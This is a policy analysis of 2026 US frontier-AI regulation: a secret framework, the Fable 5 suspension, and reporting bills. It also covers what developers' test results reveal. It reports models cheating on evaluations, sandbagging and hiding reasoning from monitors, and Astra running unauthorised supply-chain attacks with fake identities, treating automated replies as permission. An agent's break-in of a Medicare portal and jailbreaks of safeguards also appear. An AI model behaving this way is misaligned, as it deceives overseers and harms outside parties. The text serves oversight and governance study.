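The Congressional Research Service lists two frameworks that were due on 1 August, one for the benchmark and early access and one for companies to disclose their models. An official confirmed that the administration had finished its framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The CBS News and Constantin accounts mention a single framework, so the agencies may have combined the two.

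The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He noted that the public didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only.

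Nobody can check that because the text is unpublished, and the order sets no penalty for not taking part. There is some evidence of pressure, though. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The framework didn't exist yet, so the pressure can't have come from it.

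### How officials suspended Fable 5

One likely source is a government directive that Anthropic had received two weeks earlier, on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The directive required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

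The government's letter did not describe its security concern in detail, but the government appears to have known of one jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government offered only verbal evidence, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

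Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak and reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed it with officials, raising broader concerns about the most capable models. Officials didn't learn of the jailbreak from a report by Anthropic. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to red-team Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Officials therefore had access to much better information than a written report would give them, and the launch went ahead.

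The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this strains the rules. A foreigner with access to a model has only potential access to outputs it hasn't produced yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that such potential access isn't a release of technology. The Bureau could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

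Capability information can therefore lead to restrictions even when no reporting statute provides for them. Leaving test results out of a compute notification wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the information came from another company and the legal power came from a different body of law. The case also supports the critics' worry that officials will learn of a danger but have no fixed standard for judging it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and compares it to an arbitrary licence imposed after a model's release. The Brennan Center (2026) suggests that the ban may preview how the administration will regulate AI.

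Most public information about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play that evidence down. The Pentagon had also named the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, so officials might have treated another developer more gently.

### The FRONTIER Act, duty by duty

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a bill that would replace this kind of improvisation with fixed duties and a formal power to stop a model. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties increase with a company's revenue and spending over the previous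 three years:

- A "frontier developer" only has to pass the compute threshold.
- A "large" one has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

**Registration.** Under the bill, a large developer would need a current statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day. The bill doesn't give the Under Secretary the power to refuse a complete statement, as a licensing body could. The company wouldn't have to mention its training runs, so the statement isn't a compute notification.

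A company could exceed the compute threshold and still spend far less than $1 billion over three years. It would count as a frontier developer but wouldn't have to register, so officials could easily overlook it.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. The report would also cover any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Only large developers would have to write and follow such a framework, so a smaller one could truthfully report that it had made no assessments. A developer could remove sensitive details if it explained each redaction and sent the Under Secretary a full copy.

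Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Each year, an independent auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Because a developer with a modest framework could pass this audit easily, a very large developer would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves careful reviewers a lot of room to disagree.

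The verification organisation would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommended fixes. The bill sets no specific penalty for failing to make those fixes, though the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

The bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. Unlike California's law, the bill covers a loss of control even if nobody is injured. July's attack on Hugging Face would therefore more clearly have required a report under the bill, although the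 bill doesn't define "loss of control".

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk would count as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before issuing a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable. The developer could have a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

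Anthropic would have had much more protection under this procedure than it had in June. A jailbreak used to find minor, known vulnerabilities probably wouldn't count as an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. But officials who cited a smaller danger to national security might still be able to use export controls.

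The bill would create a safety regime in which large developers would have to assess their models and the government could stop a dangerous one. As in California, compute would help determine who has to report, but none of the filings expressly requires a figure for training compute.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold to keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but could not lower it if models trained with less compute became dangerous.

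The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws this provision targets.

### Seven days to report a dangerous capability

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower duty in June. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models could seriously threaten national security or public safety, using "capability or other thresholds". The developer of such a model would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened.

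The bill defines incidents very broadly. They include attempts by a model to escape human control, thefts of model weights, the discovery that a model could materially help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and near misses in which only luck prevented an incident. If testers found that an unreleased model covered by the bill could help non-experts with a dangerous pathogen, the company would probably have to report the result within a week, even though nobody had been hurt.

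Moran's bill covers some of the same test results as Executive Order 14110, but only the alarming ones. It doesn't require testing, so it could discourage companies from looking for dangers, as section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act may have done. Companies could be penalized up to $2 million a day, but only if they know of a danger or have good reason to believe one exists.

The bill addresses this problem with a safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. This could plausibly lower the legal risk of reporting enough for the developer in the earlier worked example to test again. The company would still be liable for harm that others could prove independently of the report, so it would still have most of its reason to fix the danger.

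Under the exceptions, officials could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. If the Commerce Department learned of a jailbreak through one of these reports, it might argue that suspending the model would prevent such a risk. Given what happened in June 2026, developers would probably want the second exception to be narrower.

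### The Senate draft, and where things stood in December

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure than either House bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks led by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

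The senators' proposal would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and override state AI laws. They hadn't agreed on who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The senators had published no text by 14 September, and Reuters relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, so the terms may have changed.

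The administration kept to voluntary measures. In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended ten practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

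Neither House bill nor the Senate draft appears to have become law by early December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, so Thune and Cruz would lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only less strict state laws, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Moran had become a co-chair of a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write and advance AI bills.

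Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

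## How much can officials learn from test results that developers report?

Tests can show things that a compute figure can't, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended computer and whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it that way. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, are a recent example.

### What OpenAI's tests showed about Astra

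OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The framework's top level is "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the hacking ability of its model Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

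A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It wrote one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another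 that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

The classification is still a judgement, though. The first condition requires attacks on "many" systems, and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports more mixed results on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels apparently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. An official who saw only "39% on Hard" couldn't know that.

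Test results can also show how well safeguards work. When OpenAI used jailbreaks to try to get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. A 91.5% refusal rate gives less protection the more often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the public version of Astra also has classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more useful test, in which the model passes only if it gives no dangerous help across a set number of attempts.

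The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. According to the card, other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. The announcement doesn't specify whether the 91.5% comes from the same set.

### How one test produced three scores

METR summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon", the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

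METR then had to decide how to score the cheating, and the estimate depended almost entirely on the choice:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

To see why, suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the tester leaves out the tasks it cheated on. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

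It's unclear which score officials should want. A score that counts cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules, which matters to a customer. An official worried about hacking might care more about what the model can achieve by any means, since breaking into a test to find the answer is itself a kind of hacking.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. If officials had required only the time horizon, OpenAI could truthfully have reported either 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

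Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has encountered cheating. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. AISI has also found that letting a model use more computation during a test changes its measured capability. A developer could therefore lower a model's score, without falsifying anything, by limiting the computation it can use.

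### From a test score to real-world help

Even an undisputed test score may be a poor measure of the harm a model could help someone do. The best evidence of this comes from biology. Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but most of the work of making a virus is hands-on laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues let 153 people with little laboratory experience use a real laboratory for eight weeks. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the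 three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

Without the internet group, a developer could have reported only that four novices completed the core steps with its model's help, which would probably have alarmed officials.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They had more trouble with molecular cloning, where the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

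The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it offers little reassurance about those from late 2026. Repeating it for each new model would be slow and expensive. If everyone had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, the participants alone would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, nearly five times the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of the hours that all companies' reports would take in a year. The paper came out six months after the laboratory work ended. Officials who want results before a model's release will usually have to settle for cheaper tests.

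The gap between tests and real-world harm is probably smaller for hacking than for biology. A model that takes over a real browser in a test has already done most of what an attacker would need, while a model that answers questions about biological viruses has not done the lab work of growing one.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. If it deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging, it will look less capable than it is.

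METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without its monitors detecting it. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Both Astra findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide what it is doing but don't show that it chooses to.

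This makes good results harder to interpret. Sol's cheating was obvious, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the model's misbehaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because that model might have learned to hide them. Astra, released ten weeks later, did misbehave less in OpenAI's tests. Better training may well be the reason, but a count of bad incidents can't distinguish better behaviour from better concealment. METR thinks that telling the two apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

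### Outside tests of Astra

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the hacking evaluation that the agents had been running. The test gave models the hardest tasks and left open the tempting shortcut of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a separate simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

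AISI tested Astra before its release and ranked the two models the other way round. It measured how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The tests ran in a simulation, with the classifiers that should block such behaviour turned off.

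Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right. Their tests tempted the models in different ways, and a model may misbehave in one test but not in another. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it also partly reflects skill, and Astra is better at hacking. Skill can't explain all of the difference, though, because AISI also found that Astra attempted unauthorised activities more often.

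AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or might attack more freely, believing that nobody can get hurt. AISI says only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

An official who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra was clearly safer than Sol. Socket points out that even in those results, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, although it received fewer flags than Sol overall.

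OpenAI also changed its system card after release. On 9 September it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and clarified which tests it had built after training. On 22 September it corrected several health scores that were wrong because a test had been misconfigured. An official working from the original card would have had some incorrect figures and a less cautious account of the safety results. OpenAI deserves credit for logging the changes publicly, and a government filing would need a similar log.

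Outside testers aren't always fully independent, and they make mistakes too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this newer version of Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol never succeeded. These results are arguably better evidence for OpenAI's second Critical condition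 than the examples in the company's own announcement, because AISI gave the models only a goal and planted no route.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats that made the task easier. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because it thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Astra had been public for almost three months by then, so this evidence wasn't available before its release.

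### When officials would have heard about the Medicare breach

The value of an incident report depends heavily on when it arrives. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records.

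Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The team may have discovered the incident a little earlier, but 12 August is the best available starting date for measuring how long it took to notify the government.

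| Schedule, counted from 12 August | When officials would have heard | Compared with the actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days (Moran's bill) | 19 August | 22 days earlier |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 days earlier |
| What happened | 10 September | |
| Quarterly (the 2024 Commerce proposal) | 15 October | 35 days later |

This comparison covers only timing. All three sets of rules are American, and the report would have gone to American officials. California's law probably wouldn't have covered a break-in that injured nobody.

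A quarterly report would have been slower than the notice that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about. But even under the seven-day rule, Australia would not have known about the break-in for 62 days, because OpenAI took 55 days to record it.

A deadline would have helped with the remaining 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule could require a short notice first and the details later.

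Who receives a report also matters. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Australia's cyber intelligence agency heard on 15 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September. The nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office are longer than the reporting period under Moran's bill.

Incident reports can also improve tests. OpenAI based its shortcut test on the Hugging Face attack, and AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing how models behave. It cautions that evaluators also have to spot kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so a report that covered only released models could have left out the risk.

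### What a usable report contains

For officials to make sense of a test result, the developer would have to supply at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and what tools, time and computing budget it had
- the number of attempts and successes, the range of uncertainty, and the score under each reasonable way of treating cheating
- a comparison, such as an earlier model on the same test or people working without AI
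- known faults in the test and any signs that the model recognised it, with some of the transcripts
- who ran the test, what access they had, and whether the developer could change or block their findings
- the danger level the developer assigned, which results led to it, and what evidence would have led to a different one
- dated corrections, so that officials don't rely on a figure the developer has since withdrawn

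For GPT-5.6 Sol, a report that gave only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" would omit almost all of these details. METR's own summary provides many of them in about two pages, including all three scores, the nature of the cheating, the access METR had and OpenAI's right of review.

Most of this should be easy to report for a developer that has already run the test, because the settings and transcripts are in its records. The comparison with people is expensive, and for biological risks it could require another trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. A developer that hasn't made that comparison should write "not measured" next to the benchmark score, so that officials don't mistake a high score for evidence that the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

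## What do regulators gain and lose by asking only for compute facts?

A regulator that asked only for compute facts would not have to interpret test results. Officials would know much less about each model, but they would hear about it before there was anything to test. They could use that time to find evaluators and negotiate access. The requirement would also give developers no reason to avoid testing.

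### Checking the figure against other records

Officials can compare a compute figure with records that companies keep for other reasons. Suppose a developer reports that it used 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At its rated speed, each chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week. Real training is slower, so if the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run should have taken about 16 weeks. If the cloud provider's bill covers only eight weeks, the chips would have had to average 80% of their rated speed, and officials should ask the developer how they did.

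That check catches an exaggerated figure, but developers have more reason to give a low one. A company that claims to have used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and so to have nothing to report, might have paid for enough chip time to do twice that. It could say the rest went to experiments and to running older models for customers, which would often be true.

Outside estimates of a developer's total computing capacity also don't show how much went into one model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the capacity of five leading developers, but each developer divides its capacity between research, training and inference (running a finished model). Even these totals are fairly new. In May 2026, Epoch AI still lacked good estimates for individual developers, although OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of its data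 centres.

Spending records help, but a company's total spending on research and development doesn't show how much its final training run cost. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Epoch AI took their research spending on compute from the listing documents and treated the cost of the final run as separate data.

The final training run's share of a model's cost varies a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they publish. IBM disclosed that one model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent $7–8 million on its model, and the index attributes about 80% of that to the final run. An official who knew only that a company had spent $10 million could be wrong about the final run's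 cost by a factor of four.

Officials would need the run's chip logs to do better. But an engineer and an accountant could do most of this work without judging whether a biology test was any good.

### What a thief could take

A safety report can contain information that an attacker would want, such as a transcript of a successful jailbreak or an account of where a company keeps its model weights and who can access them. A score such as "39% on Hard" isn't much use to an attacker. A government system that held jailbreak transcripts and security details for every large developer would be an attractive target.

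As an invented example, suppose each of 15 developers has a 2% chance a year of losing its safety file to hackers, and a government system with copies of all 15 has the same chance of being hacked. Without the government copies, hackers get an average of 0.3 files a year. With them, the average roughly doubles to 0.6, and hackers have a 2% chance each year of getting all 15 at once.

Some of this information is already public. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of their model weights, and thought that disclosing as much as the index requires weakens security little or not at all. Officials would need far more detail to judge whether those measures work.

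Compute facts also have some value to a thief. A rival would like to know that a competitor plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations in March, and investors might trade on it. But such a leak mostly hurts the developer, whereas a stolen jailbreak or a description of weak security could help someone attack the public or steal a model.

Regulators can also reduce the danger without giving up access to test results. Under the EU's AI Act, providers keep their results unless the AI Office asks for them, so officials don't have to store results they don't plan to read. Regulators could also inspect the most dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises. But separate forms don't guarantee separate storage. The European Commission receives compute notices, Model Reports and incident reports through the same portal.

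### Who would read the reports

How many staff a regulator needs depends on the number of models as well as the length of the form. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and warns that numbers this large could strain governments' capacity. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ by 2030.

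If an official needs an hour for each notice, notices for 81 models take about two weeks. If a team needs 600 hours to assess each full safety report, the reports take 48,600 hours, or a year's work for about 27 people. These hours are guesses, the models will arrive over several years, and no single government will receive a report on all of them. Even so, an agency that could easily handle the notices might fall far behind on the reports.

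There is little evidence on whether agencies have the right people. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) described a "severe shortage" of government staff with AI experience, but the sources for that claim date from 2020 to 2024. The EU AI Office's AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026, though a headcount doesn't show how many can judge a hacking or biology test.

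Regulators who lack experts have a reason to ask only for compute facts, but doing so may prolong the shortage. Hooker argues that a predictable number of models to examine each year would help new safety institutes build technical skill. Officials who read only compute notices would get no practice with harder material.

### A 10²⁶ model, two years later

Officials mainly lose knowledge of what a model can do. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. Their compute notices would look identical.

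Compute also becomes a worse guide over time, because developers learn to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations t years later takes:

compute needed = 10²⁶ / rᵗ

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer can match the original model after two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations (10²⁶ / 9). If it falls sixfold each year, the developer needs about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ / 36).

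| Years later | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

All of these later models are below a threshold of 10²⁶, so their developers would have nothing to report in a country that used that threshold. The matching model drops below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

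Both rates are assumptions, and after three years the two columns differ by a factor of eight. There is probably no single correct rate, because some capabilities improve steadily with compute and others erratically, and a technique that saves compute on a small model may save less on a large one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, caution that current estimates of these savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

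The matching model would no longer be at the frontier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, they would use 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations after two years. Officials would have received a notice about the original model and had two years to prepare for others like it, but they wouldn't know who was training them.

### When newer models use less compute

A newer flagship model doesn't always use more training compute than the last one. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stage after the main training run, on a smaller model. The exact figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern. But an official who ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by compute alone would probably have paid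 more attention to the older model.

Developers can also reduce training compute by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in ways like this cuts the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they want regulators to account for it. Regulators might then count a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train as if it had taken 2 × 10²⁶.

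Inference compute is harder to account for. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimal amount of inference compute can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶. But a GPT-4-level model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that counted inference would depend on both the model and how people use it. A developer can't report that use in a notice before training, because it doesn't know how long customers will let the model work on each problem.

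A compute notice could also ask developers to name any model they distilled from and to state how much compute they spent on fine-tuning. The notice would stay short, and neither answer requires a test. But only developers that already have to file would answer these questions. Regulators would still not learn about a distilled model below the compute threshold unless lawmakers also changed how they count compute.

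### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Hooker thinks such repairs don't go far enough. She calls today's compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because small models are improving so fast. On one public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. But parameter count doesn't measure training compute, because a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of data. This comparison therefore makes it look as if the better models needed less compute than they did.

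Her argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error on text, but regulators want to know when it will be able to do something dangerous. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and many abilities don't follow a smooth curve. She wrote that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number.

The American order's separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models shows how arbitrary a compute threshold can be. By the time Hooker wrote, one such model had already used six times that much compute in training, but it did not appear much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

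Hooker notes that doctors can use a fixed cut-off for birth weight because the distribution barely changes from year to year. For AI, she prefers a moving threshold, like the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises with wages. Regulators would look closely at the top 5–10% of models released each year, ranked on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that worry regulators most.

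A rule covering the top-scoring 10% of models would keep up with progress better than a fixed threshold, but it would need more reporting. Somebody would have to score hundreds of models, and the developers of ordinary models would have to supply the information. A developer also couldn't tell before training whether its model would make the list, so officials would lose much of their advance warning. If companies released twice as many models, officials would also have twice as many to examine.

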